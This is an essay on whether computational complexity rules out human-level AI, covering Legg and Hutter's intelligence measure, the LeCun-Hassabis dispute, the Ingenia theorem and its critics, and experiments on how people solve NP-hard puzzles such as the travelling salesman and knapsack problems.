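A commenter on Squark's post in the mid-2010s gave the most precise version of this reply. The commenter granted Squark's whole principle and accepted that complexity may rule out magic wands, but saw no problem for human-level AGI, because people aren't magic wands either. The commenter did find strongly superhuman AGI more speculative for this reason. The commenter also thought that average difficulty over naturally arising problems is what matters for AI, but admitted that researchers understand very little about which distributions of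 problems count as natural.

### The stream cipher and the exam

Squark answered that "magic wandness" is a matter of degree. On this view, intelligence lies on a scale with no sharp line between intelligent and unintelligent agents, and the difficulty of producing an agent grows very fast towards the top.

That is a reasonable correction, but it supports the critic's case more than Squark's. If a perfect problem solver is at the top of the scale and people are somewhere below, we can't infer anything about the human position from the impossibility of reaching the top. Squark would need to know how steeply the difficulty rises and how far up people are. Knowing that the growth is exponential isn't enough, since 2^n is only 1,024 when n is 10. Another commenter similarly objected that complexity theory is a bad analogy for reaching a fixed level of intelligence, because it describes how difficulty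 grows. Elsewhere in the thread, Squark conceded that AGI could have exponential complexity while the human level remained feasible with the resources people have, and that a definite answer would take much more work.

The critic also attacked the scale itself. Squark had in mind a variant of a measure that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007, which gives an agent π the score

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

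The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could generate. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the environment. Simple environments therefore get the most weight, as short programs do in Solomonoff induction. Squark's variant also accounts for the time and memory an agent uses.

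The critic's example was a stream cipher, which is also an obstacle to fast Solomonoff induction. If the program takes 2,000 bits and the secret key takes 128, a million digits of the stream can be described in only 2,128 bits. The digits are also simple by Levin complexity, a stricter standard that adds the logarithm of the program's running time to its length, since a billion steps add only about 30 bits. But someone who sees the digits without the key faces 2^128 possible keys, and trying a billion per second would take about 10^22 years. If the cipher is secure, no agent will predict the next digit noticeably more often than a coin toss would. The critic objected that measures of this kind treat predicting the digits as a task that a smart AI should find easy.

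Squark replied with the example of an exam. The examiner sets a collection of problems, each with its own time limit, and a candidate's result is a weighted sum of the marks. Everybody gets zero for the problems that nobody can solve in time, so those problems don't affect the comparison between candidates.

For example, suppose an exam has ten questions worth ten marks each, and three are impossible in the time allowed. One candidate answers five of the others and another answers four, so they score 50 and 40. If the impossible questions are removed, they score 71% and 57% of the remaining marks, so their order stays the same. Guessing doesn't change the order either, as long as everyone's guesses on the impossible questions are equally good on average, as they are with a secure cipher.

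So the cipher doesn't spoil the ranking, because the weight in Legg and Hutter's formula determines how many marks a success would earn, not how easily success should come. The exam does simplify by giving each problem its own time limit, which real agents seldom have. If the candidates had three hours for the whole paper, someone who spent two of them on an impossible question would lose marks elsewhere. The exam would then partly measure knowing when to give up, which seems like an improvement, since that is part of intelligence.

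The critic had a better point about design. If a theory of intelligence gives a lot of weight to intractable problems, any agent guaranteed to perform well on all of them will need impractical amounts of time or memory. One can accept the theory and conclude that nobody will build a practical general agent except by a freak accident, or decide that the theory needs work and look for a version that removes or discounts the intractable problems. Squark replied that the measure involves scores and no guarantees.

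But without guarantees, the argument that complexity blocks AI doesn't work. In Squark's exam, people get zero on the impossible questions and still count as intelligent, so a machine could also get zero on them and match people's result. Squark meant the exam to defend the measure, and it does, but it also illustrates the critic's reply well. Squark's remaining point is that a program that scores as well as people do may be hard to find.

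### LeCun and Hassabis on the word "general"

In December 2025 two of the best-known people in AI argued in public about whether human intelligence is general. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, had said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He said people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, but human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to us. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* quotes his main example: "Chess. We suck." He says the brain is too slow and has too little memory to explore a large tree of possible moves.

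Hassabis replied on the social network X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any practical, finite system has to specialise to some extent in the kind of problem it learns. His claim was about what is possible in theory, "in the Turing Machine sense". A Turing machine is an idealized computer with unlimited memory, and Hassabis described both brains and today's large AI models as approximate Turing machines. He wrote that such a system can learn anything computable if it has enough time, memory and data. He also found it amazing that people had invented chess with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

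LeCun gave a more mathematical argument in an older interview, AI Podcast's *Yann LeCun*. The optic nerve has about a million fibres. If each carries one bit, recognizing a pattern means computing a function that turns a million bits into a yes or a no. With two input bits there are four possible inputs and 2^4 = 16 such functions. With a million bits there are 2^(2^1,000,000) functions. A brain can compute only a tiny fraction of these. If it has 10^14 connections between neurons and 32 bits describe each one, it has at most 2^(3.2 × 10^15) configurations. That exponent has 16 digits, while the exponent in the number of functions has 301,030.

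The counting is sound, but it applies equally to every computer anyone could build. Nearly all of those functions are patternless tables of yeses and noes that nobody would want to compute. A system could miss practically all of them and still handle every problem people care about. So the argument shows that people aren't universal, but Hassabis hadn't claimed they were, and it doesn't show that they are narrow in any way that matters in practice.

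Hassabis's standard has the opposite fault of being too easy to meet. A clerk who tries every assignment can solve any 3-SAT formula, given enough time and paper, and would be "general" in the Turing-machine sense. With 100 variables, the clerk would need far longer than the age of the universe. *Complexity no Bar to AI* makes a similar point about an ant, which might come to understand human civilization if it had billions of years and galaxies full of notebooks. No such ant will ever exist, and even if one did, the understanding would be in the notebooks.

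LeCun returned to the subject as a co-author of *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). He and his co-authors deny confusing "general" with "universal" intelligence. Universal intelligence, they write, means acting intelligently in all computable environments, while Hassabis seems to use "general" for the ability to adapt to any computable task given time and resources. They think people can do neither. Even if brains are roughly equivalent to Turing machines, and they doubt that this is obvious, people have finite memory, time and attention and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. This is a good answer to Hassabis because the patient clerk does not have these limits.

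Their case that truly general AI is infeasible is weaker. It relies on the "no free lunch" theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. In a simple relative of the theorem, any rule for predicting the third bit of a three-bit sequence from the other two is right for exactly four of the eight possible sequences. No rule beats any other when every sequence counts equally. But some sequences are more common in the world than others, and a measure such as Legg and Hutter's gives simple ones more weight. Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a finite supply of energy, spread over infinitely many tasks, leaves almost nothing for each. That would follow if every task had to be learned separately, but someone who has learned to read doesn't start from nothing with each new book. When they call generality "intractable", they mean that it wastes limited resources, which isn't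 what complexity theorists mean by the word.

"General" has had at least four meanings in these arguments, and the barrier from complexity applies to them very differently.

| What "general" requires | Do people qualify? | Does P ≠ NP rule it out for machines? |
|---|---|---|
| Solving every instance quickly | No | Yes |
| Acting well in every computable environment | No | Yes, if it means every environment without exception |
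| Learning anything computable, with unlimited time, memory and data | Roughly, according to Hassabis | No |
| Matching people on the cognitive tasks they perform | Yes, by definition | Not by itself |

Goldfeder and colleagues take a view of the last meaning similar to the one in the reply. They reject definitions of AGI that take people as the standard, such as matching the versatility of a well-educated adult, but mostly because they think it is inconsistent to call such a system general and the goal is too modest. They call a definition infeasible only when they think it demands strong performance over far too wide a range. They propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence", a system that can learn to exceed people at anything important that people do and can also do things that people cannot. LeCun has long combined these views. In a talk at Columbia University he said that he hated the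 term AGI because people are highly specialised, but Columbia Engineering reports that he believes machines can reach human-level intelligence.

Neither LeCun nor Hassabis thinks that people can solve every hard problem, or that machines must do so to reach the human level. They have disagreed much more about timing. At Davos in January 2026, both said that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, were not a path to human-level intelligence, according to Fortune (2026). Later that year, The Decoder reports, LeCun suggested that current language models aren't intelligent at all, since real intelligence shows in solving new problems without prior training. Hassabis has instead shortened his forecast. In February he expected AGI within five to ten years, and by late October, according to 程's account of an interview with the *Wall Street Journal*, he expected it in two or three.

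## The case that finding a human-level system is intractable

The reply from human limits doesn't refute Squark's main claim, because a system that takes little compute to run can still be extremely hard to find. A laptop with the right 128-bit key can open an encrypted file in a moment, but someone who has to guess the key faces about 3.4 × 10^38 possibilities. Meeting a person who knows the key doesn't make it any easier to guess.

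To answer Squark, one needs an example of a process that found a human-level system at a bearable cost. The obvious candidate is evolution.

### Squark's search through programs

Squark treats the design of an AGI as an optimization problem, in which the designer has to find a program that scores high on an intelligence measure like Legg and Hutter's, adjusted for time and memory. Squark conjectures that the work grows exponentially with the program's length. This is true of blind search, because each extra bit doubles the number of programs to try.

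The conjecture has to mean that no method does much better than going through a list of programs, since nobody designs software that way. Squark supports this only with the loose analogies to complete problems and Solomonoff induction. One commenter objected that a designer doesn't need the best program of a given length, and that fast algorithms get close to the optimum for many NP-hard problems. The commenter concluded that even a proof that finding the best program is NP-hard would tell us nothing about finding a human-level one. Squark mostly agreed but thought such a proof would still be some reason to consider the design infeasible. It would be a weak reason, because NP-hard problems differ so much in how well fast algorithms can approximate them.

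Squark also guesses that intelligent programs have high Levin complexity, meaning that any program that generates one must be long or slow. Another commenter pointed out that search time adds little to this measure. Going through 2^100 candidates adds only about a hundred bits, while even a modest program takes up several kilobytes. A high score might therefore mean only that the intelligent program is long, and engineers routinely write long programs by building and testing the parts separately.

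### Evolution as a search that succeeded

Evolution had limited resources and no foresight, yet it produced human brains. If finding such brains is intractable, evolution's success needs explaining. Squark explains it as a selection effect. In a large enough universe, even an extremely improbable event happens somewhere. Whether intelligent life arises on one suitable planet in ten or one in 10^30, everyone who wonders about it lives on a planet where it arose, so we can't infer from its arising on Earth which figure is closer.

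Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom had examined this problem in 2012 in *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?*. Squark read their paper only after a commenter recommended it, and then admitted that the post's treatment was naive.

The answer depends partly on a dispute about how to reason from one's own existence. Under the self-indication assumption, people should favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. The one-in-ten hypothesis implies 10^29 times as many inhabited planets as its rival, so our existence is overwhelming evidence that intelligence evolves easily. Many philosophers distrust this assumption because it would also make us nearly certain, without looking beyond our own existence, that the universe has an enormous population. Under the self-sampling assumption, people should instead reason as if they were randomly selected from the observers who actually exist. The number of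 observers then no longer matters, and any evidence has to come from the details of how life evolved.

The selection effect guarantees only that our own ancestors got through every step, so it gives no reason to expect that other lineages did. Yet octopuses learn flexibly and solve puzzles, although their last common ancestor with people lived more than 500 million years ago and had at most a very simple nervous system. Crows also evolved their intelligence separately from us. If the step from simple nerves to flexible learning happened on only one planet in a billion, we shouldn't expect it to have happened several times on this one. Any very improbable step probably came earlier, at the origin of life or of complex cells, which engineers don't have to repeat, or later, beyond the level that octopuses and crows have reached. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that a probabilistic version of the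 argument from evolution still holds.

Squark tentatively places the hard step between chimpanzees and people. This avoids the objection about octopuses, but it means the step came improbably early. If a step is very unlikely to happen in the time available but happens anyway, it is about equally likely to have happened at any moment in that time, a result that goes back to the physicist Brandon Carter. Squark estimates that the Earth will have trees for about 600 million more years. If the step became possible only with the chimpanzee-like ancestors of roughly seven million years ago, the time available is about 607 million years, and the chance that the step came in the first seven million is about 7/607, or a little over 1%.

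To solve this, Squark divides intelligence into an easy module, which natural selection could improve gradually, and a hard module, which appeared by luck and replaced a crude substitute. The lucky event could then have happened at any time since animals had what the easy module requires. Squark's best guess is that it requires hands, which the post dates to 100 million years ago. This raises the chance to 100/700, or one in seven, so the coincidence is no longer remarkable. But there is no independent evidence for the hard module, and it would have to be something that nobody can build up in small steps.

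A commenter suggested that getting from worm to chimpanzee was harder than getting from chimpanzee to human, because computers of the mid-2010s could beat people at chess and *Jeopardy!* but couldn't match a wolf at recognizing objects in a forest or running through it. Machines have since become good at recognizing objects. They have also become fluent in language without anybody copying a brain. If a hard module separates people from chimpanzees, language is one of the things it would most likely contain.

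Even if human intelligence was no fluke, evolution's success puts only a very loose upper limit on the computation needed to find it. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* estimates that simulating a billion years of evolving nervous systems within one year would take between 10^31 and 10^44 operations a second. The lower figure is billions of times beyond any existing computer. But evolution wasn't a search for intelligence, and most of its trials went into insects, immune systems and everything else. Engineers searching specifically for intelligence should need far fewer trials, but nobody knows how many.

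Squark suggested avoiding the search by copying the brain. Researchers could reverse-engineer it, perhaps in a government project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, and then either modify it or extract the hard module and write the rest. A commenter suggested copying the brain's growth instead, because every child's development repeats that process reliably, however improbable the brain's origin was. The human genome has about three billion letters, or about 750 megabytes at two bits each, and much of it has nothing to do with the brain.

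A developer can also copy what people say and do, which is much more accessible than a brain or a genome. Today's language models start this way, by training on enormous amounts of human writing.

### The Ingenia theorem

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to have proved that learning from human behaviour cannot produce a human-level system in any realistic amount of time. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under much better conditions than any real engineer. Her data contain no errors or bias, and she can use any machine learning method, including those nobody has invented yet.

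They also grant that human thinking is a form of computation, so an algorithm that behaves like a person exists, and it may even be fast. They argue only that finding it is intractable, and that this holds even under the "tractable cognition thesis", the view that people's minds perform only tractable computations.

The task they set her is called AI-by-Learning. She receives a limit K and a way of drawing samples of human behaviour, and must find a program of at most K bits whose algorithm A satisfies

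Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

where the probability is over situations s drawn from the distribution D_n. The symbols have these meanings:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| D | The distribution of human behaviour, from which she draws pairs of a situation and a behaviour |
| n | The length in bits of the description of a situation |
| D_n | The same distribution for situations of length n |
| s | A situation, written as a string of n bits |
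| B | The set of all possible behaviours, written as strings of a fixed length |
| B_s | The behaviours that a person might show in situation s |
| \|B_s\|/\|B\| | The chance that a behaviour picked at random is one of those |
| A(s) | What the algorithm does in situation s |
| K | The most bits her program may take up |
| ε(n) | The margin by which the algorithm must beat chance |
| δ(n) | The probability with which her method must find such an algorithm |

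Both ε(n) and δ(n) can be very small. They only have to be "non-negligible", which means at least 1/n^d for some fixed power d once n is large. Suppose a person might show either of two behaviours out of a possible eight, so that a behaviour picked at random is acceptable 25% of the time. If n = 1,000 and ε(n) and δ(n) are both 1/n², an algorithm only has to behave acceptably in 25.0001% of situations, and Dr. Ingenia's method only has to produce such an algorithm once in a million attempts.

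Van Rooij and colleagues call their result the Ingenia theorem: AI-by-Learning is intractable. The proof is a reduction from a problem they call Perfect-vs-Chance, whose hardness they take from a 2022 paper by Shuichi Hirahara. In this problem, the data are pairs (x, y), where x is a string of n bits and y is a single bit. There is also a size limit k and a promise that one of two things is true:

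- Some efficient program of at most k bits predicts y from x perfectly.
- No program of at most k bits, however slow, is right with a probability above 1/2 + 1/2^(n^c), where c is a constant between 0 and 1.

The problem is to decide which case holds. For n = 100 and c = 0.9, the margin in the second case is about 10^−19, so the choice is between a perfect rule and essentially nothing. The cases can still be hard to tell apart, because a short rule can leave no visible trace in the data, just as a good cipher leaves no visible pattern in its output. Hirahara proved that telling them apart is NP-hard.

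Now suppose that somebody has a fast method M for AI-by-Learning. It would solve Perfect-vs-Chance as follows:

1. Take any instance of Perfect-vs-Chance. Treat each x as a situation and the matching y as the only acceptable behaviour. There are two possible behaviours, so chance is 1/2. Set K equal to k.
2. Run M on samples from the instance. It returns a program of at most k bits.
3. Draw fresh samples and count how often the program is right.
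4. Repeat the last two steps many times and keep the program with the best result.
5. If the best program does clearly better than 1/2, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise answer that none does.

If a perfect program exists, M must sometimes find a program that beats chance; otherwise it never can, because every program that short is useless. Suppose n = 100 and both ε(n) and δ(n) are 1/100. If a perfect program exists, the chance that M fails on all of 1,000 runs is below 1 in 20,000. Testing each program on 250,000 fresh samples makes it easy to tell one that is right 51% of the time from one that guesses, since luck alone shifts the result by only about a tenth of a percentage point. The numbers of runs and samples grow polynomially with n, so the whole procedure would be a fast randomized algorithm for an NP-hard problem, and most experts believe that none exists.

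The conclusion depends on that belief, like the other hardness results in complexity theory, although van Rooij and colleagues describe the task as "provably infeasible". They conclude that any AI system companies produce in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", which looks human in casual tests but is wrong in exponentially many situations. They extend this to abilities such as language, reasoning and perception, which they regard as just as open-ended as the whole mind. They also argue that engineers could not build a mind piece by piece, because a fast way of modelling the pieces and putting them together would be a fast way of modelling the whole.

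They mainly target the claim that AGI is inevitable. They argue that anyone who makes this claim must have a tractable procedure that provably finds a human-like system. That is a fair demand if "inevitable" means logically guaranteed. But most people who predict AGI mean that it is very likely, and a prediction can be right without a proof. In 1990 nobody had a procedure that would provably produce a chess program better than the world champion, but IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997.

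### Whose behaviour?

The reduction seems sound for the problem as formally stated. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects that the formal problem is not specific to people. The first step of the reduction gives M the data from Perfect-vs-Chance, which can follow any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. A method that learns from human behaviour might fail on those data, and the reduction would then fail too. If M must work on every such distribution, the proof holds, but the theorem then means only that no fast method can learn everything that a fast program can generate. That has been well known in outline since Leslie Valiant's work on learning in 1984.

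Human behaviour is far from arbitrary. If the situations are photographs, they have the regular structure of natural images, and if the behaviours are people's chess moves, they mostly follow the rules of chess. Guerzhoy compares the argument to calling a particular formula hard because SAT is NP-complete, without checking whether every clause has only two variables, which would make the formula easy to solve.

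The same proof would show that computers can't learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled images. Replacing "human behaviour" with "ImageNet labels" throughout leaves the mathematics unchanged. Yet in 2012 a neural network learned to classify them well. A defender might answer that ImageNet is a fixed, finite collection, while the theorem concerns situations of growing size. But Guerzhoy also gives the example of learning whether an image's average brightness is above or below the midpoint of the scale. This is easy for images of any size, yet the proof would imply that it is intractable.

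More fundamentally, a theorem of this kind can't be about one distribution. Van Rooij and colleagues grant that some algorithm generates human behaviour. If that algorithm is efficient and fits within K bits, a "learner" that ignores its data and prints the algorithm would immediately solve AI-by-Learning for human behaviour. Nobody knows the algorithm, so nobody can write this learner, but its existence is enough to make the problem tractable in the technical sense. For the same reason, no single 3-SAT formula is intractable. A repaired theorem would need a family of distributions, such as one for each way human minds might have turned out, and a proof that the family includes hard ones.

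The low bar, which is meant to strengthen the result because even beating chance slightly is supposed to be infeasible, creates another problem. A program that responds to everything with "Sorry, could you say that again?" would beat chance by a wide margin, because people might say this in a great many situations but would almost never say a random string of letters. The formal task therefore looks easy for actual human behaviour, and all the difficulty comes from distributions unlike it.

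This also undermines the claim that the theorem gives a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task. Perfect data make Dr. Ingenia's job easier than a real engineer's, but having to succeed on every distribution makes it harder. As Guerzhoy notes, nobody has shown that the job is easier overall.

One might try to repair the proof by finding human behaviour that is hard to learn. People can follow instructions, so perhaps their behaviour includes the inputs and outputs of every possible algorithm, including ciphers. Guerzhoy doubts this, because human working memory is small and people use pen and paper for long computations. Each step may be easy to learn if the data include what they write down, but otherwise the task may be impossible and uninteresting. Nobody could learn to predict messages that a person has encrypted with a secret one-time pad, a random key as long as the message.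 The data might also contain computer code for most of the algorithms that people actually follow, which would make those algorithms much easier to learn.

A repaired proof would also have to deal with inductive bias, a learning method's built-in preference for some rules over others. The network that succeeded on ImageNet applied the same small filters to every part of an image, so what it learned about a cat's ear in one corner helped it recognize an ear in another. That preference helps with photographs but is no use for encrypted data. No learning method is best for every distribution, but a particular method may suit human behaviour very well. Guerzhoy concedes that we may never find the right biases for AGI and claims only that nobody has proved we can't.

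He does not claim to have shown that human behaviour is tractable to learn, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved AGI inevitable. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026) sorts sceptical arguments in general by the kind of limit they invoke, such as uncomputability or intractability, and likewise concludes that even those that can be formalized are far from proven. The usual reasons are that the relevant cognitive science isn't developed enough or that worst-case results don't cover average cases.

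### Training a network with three nodes

Researchers had a smaller version of this dispute in the 1980s. In 1988, Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that training a neural network with only three nodes is NP-complete. Their network has n inputs, two hidden nodes that receive those inputs, and an output node that receives the hidden nodes' results. Each node multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds up the products and outputs yes if the total is above a threshold. Given a list of examples with their correct answers, the problem is to decide whether any weights and thresholds make the network get them all right.

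The proof translates a puzzle called set splitting into training examples. Given some people and a list of groups of them, the task is to divide the people between two rooms so that no group is entirely in one room. This is impossible for three people if the groups are the three pairs they can form, because two of the three must share a room.

The puzzle can be turned into training data for a network with one input per person. The correct output is yes when every input is 0, no when exactly one input is 1, and yes when the 1s mark a listed group. In the simplest version, the output node outputs yes only if both hidden nodes do. One of the hidden nodes must therefore output no for each person taken alone, and that node determines the person's room. If a whole listed group were in one room, each member's weight alone would pull that node's total below the threshold, and their combined weights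 would pull it lower still. The network would then wrongly output no for that group. So weights that fit the examples exist only if the puzzle has a solution, and any solution can be used to construct such weights. Adding a few examples extends the proof to networks whose output node can also vary.

Despite this theorem, engineers went on to train networks with millions of nodes. One reason is that they rarely need perfect answers on every example. Another is that the difficulty comes partly from the network being so small. With one hidden node for each person, the examples above are trivial to fit, even when the puzzle has no solution. Each node rejects the example containing only its own person and accepts every other example on the list, with weights that are easy to write down. Blum and Rivest gave a case where a more powerful network is easier to train, and they recommended choosing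 a network and input encoding to suit the problem, which is close to Guerzhoy's point about inductive bias.

Perfect-vs-Chance has a similar size limit. Its second case excludes only programs of at most k bits, so a longer program might still predict well. The reduction therefore doesn't apply to a learner that may use a program much larger than the smallest that works, and developers usually train neural networks this way.

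Allowing larger programs doesn't remove all the difficulty, though, because a program can fit its examples without learning anything that helps with new ones. Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed in 2017 that standard image networks could perfectly fit small photographs with randomly assigned labels. On new photographs such networks did no better than chance, since random labels contain no pattern to learn. And Michael Kearns and Valiant had proved in 1989 that, if standard cryptographic assumptions hold, shallow networks can compute some functions that no fast method can learn, whatever the form or size of the program it returns. So the general lesson of the Ingenia theorem, that no fast method learns everything, doesn't depend on the size limit, though its application to people remains unproved either way.

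Engineers successfully trained networks on photographs despite Blum and Rivest's theorem, but they had to try it to find out that it would work. Their success is a good reason not to treat the Ingenia theorem as a barrier, but it is much weaker evidence that training will reach the human level.

### Decoys and the evidence from current systems

Van Rooij and Guest do not appear to have answered Guerzhoy in print, and they still stand by the result. In *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (June 2026), they warn psychologists not to confuse AI systems with minds or with theories of the mind. In Radboud University's *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, van Rooij says that AI systems "can never be sufficiently trained to reach human-level cognition" and that even astronomical resources wouldn't get companies close. She thinks companies will produce a decoy at best.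 Her claim goes further than the 2024 paper, which mostly limited its predictions to the next few decades.

An AI system's performance can't refute the theorem. The theorem rules out a fast method that works for every distribution as situations grow without limit, so a system could still succeed with one distribution at the sizes people have tested. Failures can't confirm the theorem either, because a system may make mistakes due to poor data, a bad design or too little training, whether or not human behaviour is intractable to learn.

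Current systems provide evidence about whether human behaviour is one of the hard distributions. Van Rooij and colleagues write that the AIs produced in practice fail to meet even the low standard in their definition, which is very hard to believe of the standard as they wrote it. There are more than 10^71 strings of 50 letters and spaces, and hardly any of them would be a sensible reply to a given question. A chatbot that gave a human-like reply once in a hundred times would be far above chance, and today's chatbots do much better than that. No one has observed their performance fall to chance level as situations get longer, and the theorem gives no reason to expect this for human behaviour in particular.

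Van Rooij and colleagues cite studies in which neural networks seemed human-like in speech recognition, vision or language, but stricter tests showed that they make quite different mistakes from people. These findings are good reasons for caution in using AI systems as models of the mind or as substitutes for participants in experiments. But Van Rooij and colleagues also say that anyone who finds an AI very human-like isn't testing it critically enough. Taken as a rule, this would make every success a sign of poor testing, so no result could count against their view.

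Guest separately argues that prediction isn't explanation. People used tables to predict the tides long before they understood them, she tells Radboud University, and a system that predicts what a person will do likewise doesn't explain the behavior. This seems right, and it would matter to psychologists even without the Ingenia theorem. But the analogy fits the theorem poorly. Tide tables are excellent at forecasting high water, while the theorem is supposed to show that the system's predictions can't be any good.

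Behaving like people is also different from performing as well as they do, but the paper groups both under "human(-like or -level)" cognition. Under AI-by-Learning, an action is correct only if a person might have taken it. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess from only the rules and games against itself. It became far stronger than any human player, and some of its best moves were ones few people would have considered. Judged as an imitation of human chess, it makes errors all the time. So even if someone proved that nobody can learn to imitate people, a system might still match human performance by learning in some other way.

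## Whether people solve hard instances

The reply from human limits depends on the factual claim that people have no fast method that solves every instance of planning, inference or proof. The history of mathematics is good evidence that this is true of proof. Pierre de Fermat wrote down his last theorem around 1637, and generations of mathematicians failed to prove it before Andrew Wiles completed a proof in 1994. Some experiments by psychologists and economists seem to count against the reply because people do surprisingly well on optimization puzzles.

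### Drawing short tours

In 1996 James MacGregor and Thomas Ormerod gave 45 people seven maps of ten points each and asked them to draw the shortest round trip through each map. In a second experiment, 20 people did the same with seven maps of twenty points. They had up to five minutes per map. *A model of human performance on the travelling salesperson problem* (MacGregor, Ormerod and Chronicle, 2000) reports that the average tour was 3.8% longer than the shortest possible one for ten points and 6.3% longer for twenty. A map of twenty points has about 6 × 10^16 different tours, so people could not have checked them all. A simple computer rule, always moving to the nearest unvisited point, gave tours that were on average 6.0% and 11.5% longer than the shortest.

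The layout of the points helps people a great deal. On a flat map, the shortest tour visits the points on the outer boundary in order and never crosses itself. People seem to see this without being told. Of the 455 tours, 449 followed the boundary order and only 11 had crossing lines.

Dry, Lee and colleagues tested larger maps in *Human Performance on Visually Presented Traveling Salesperson Problems* (2006). Forty people each drew tours on a computer screen for twelve maps, which ranged from 10 to 120 points in steps of 10, with no time limit. The excess length rose with the number of points and levelled off at about 11% beyond 70 points. Their time grew almost in proportion to the number of points, from roughly 23 seconds for 10 points to three and a half minutes for 120.

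Those tours were about 11% longer than the shortest possible, and Arora and Mitchell's fast algorithms for flat maps can get much closer than that. The real gap may be slightly larger than 11%, because Dry and colleagues used a heuristic to estimate the best tours. If people had found the shortest tours, that would have been astonishing and would have counted against the reply.

Yan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-like Solutions in Combinatorial Optimization via Learning and Search*, report a much larger experiment, run as a game on the Chinese app WeChat. In it, 1,107 people produced over 20 million tours of 150,000 maps. Maps had 10 to 24 cities, and players had two seconds per city. On average, tours were 6.2% longer than the shortest possible on 10-city maps, rising steadily to 11.0% on 24-city maps, where almost nobody found the shortest one. The players could probably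 have done better, since they were in a hurry and their prizes depended on how many rounds they finished, not on how short their tours were.

Yan and colleagues also trained a neural network on optimal tours and then rewarded it for producing short ones, without showing it any human tours. They had it generate 100 tours for each map and kept the shortest. These tours resembled people's about as closely as tours from a network trained on human ones did. The resemblance was far from perfect for both networks, but it suggests that an ordinary program can reproduce much of what people do on this task.

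### Packing a knapsack

Drawing a tour suits human eyesight, while the knapsack problem, which is also NP-hard, relies more on arithmetic. The task is to choose the most valuable selection from a set of items, each with a weight and a value, without exceeding a weight limit.

In *How Humans Solve Complex Problems* (Murawski and Bossaerts, 2016), twenty people tried eight of these puzzles twice each, with four minutes per attempt. The puzzles had ten or twelve items, according to *Not so smart?*, a 2023 drug trial that reused them. Twelve items allow 4,096 selections, which a computer can check in well under a second. People found the best selection in 37.4% of attempts, with success rates ranging from under 3% on the hardest puzzle to 74% on the easiest.

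Participants' answers were still worth 97.4% of the best possible value on average, compared with 85.3% for items picked at random until nothing more fits. Participants were paid for getting close, so they had little reason to search for the last few percent. They also kept searching long after their answers had stopped improving, and those who found the best selection didn't appear to realize it.

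Murawski and Bossaerts measured a puzzle's difficulty by how many items someone must choose correctly before a simple "greedy" rule can complete the best selection. The rule takes items in order of value per unit of weight, highest first. Suppose the limit is 10 kilograms and there are three items: one of 6 kilograms worth $9, and two of 5 kilograms worth $7 each. The greedy rule takes the $9 item first, because it is worth the most per kilogram, which leaves no room for the others. The best selection is the two $7 items, worth $14. Someone who picks one of these and then follows the rule gets the right answer, so this puzzle has a difficulty of one. People succeeded less often as difficulty rose.

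Trying harder doesn't necessarily help. *Carsten Murawski's research overview* (Murawski, 2026) reports that people who took Ritalin, dextroamphetamine or modafinil before attempting the puzzles in the drug trial spent more time and tried more moves, but their searching became more random and less productive.

### People and computers find the same instances hard

People may use methods other than the greedy rule. In *Task-independent metrics of computational hardness predict human cognitive performance*, Franco, Doroc and colleagues (2022) used measures of difficulty that don't depend on any particular method. They asked yes-or-no questions about three NP-complete problems, so guessing would be right half the time. The knapsack data came from one of their earlier experiments.

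| Problem | Size of each instance | Time limit | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-SAT | 5 variables | 110 seconds | 87% |
| Travelling salesman | 20 cities | 40 seconds | 85% |
| Knapsack | 6 items | 25 seconds | 83% |

In the 3-SAT experiment, 24 people saw each clause as a light bulb with three switches and had to decide whether some setting of the switches would light every bulb. The instances had five variables, and so only 32 possible assignments, but people still gave the wrong answer about one time in eight.

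People made more mistakes on the kinds of instances that are also hard for computers. With so few variables, random formulas switch from mostly satisfiable to mostly unsatisfiable at about 4.8 clauses per variable, compared with 4.27 for very large formulas. People were less accurate near this threshold than well below or well above it, and the same pattern appeared in the other two problems. In the travelling salesman task, the odds of a right answer were roughly eight times lower near the threshold.

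Franco and colleagues also measured how close each question was to the borderline between yes and no. For example, it is easy to say whether a tour of under 3,000 kilometres exists if the shortest tour is 2,000 kilometres, but hard if it is 2,990. This measure explained 74% of the differences in average accuracy between instances of the travelling salesman problem and 47% for the knapsack problem. It explained only 17% for 3-SAT, partly because it gives all satisfiable formulas the same score.

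These results suggest that people search through possibilities, as programs do, and run out of time when the search is long. If people had a method that worked equally well on every instance, we would not expect this pattern of failures.

Recent work has extended this to approximate answers. In *How Well Can Humans Approximate Optimality in Computationally Hard Problems?*, Yadav, Hsu and colleagues gave people problems that differ in how closely fast algorithms can approximate the best answer. Murawski reports that people's answers were worse on problems that are theoretically harder to approximate. Human performance on the flat-map travelling salesman problem therefore overstates how well people do on NP-hard problems in general, because it is one of the NP-hard problems that fast algorithms approximate best.

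Murawski also describes a 2025 experiment on inference, in which people updated their beliefs based on new evidence. The more computation an update required, the further their beliefs were from the correct probabilities. In another experiment, people picked the better of two credit cards with features taken from the real market, and on the harder pairs they did little better than chance.

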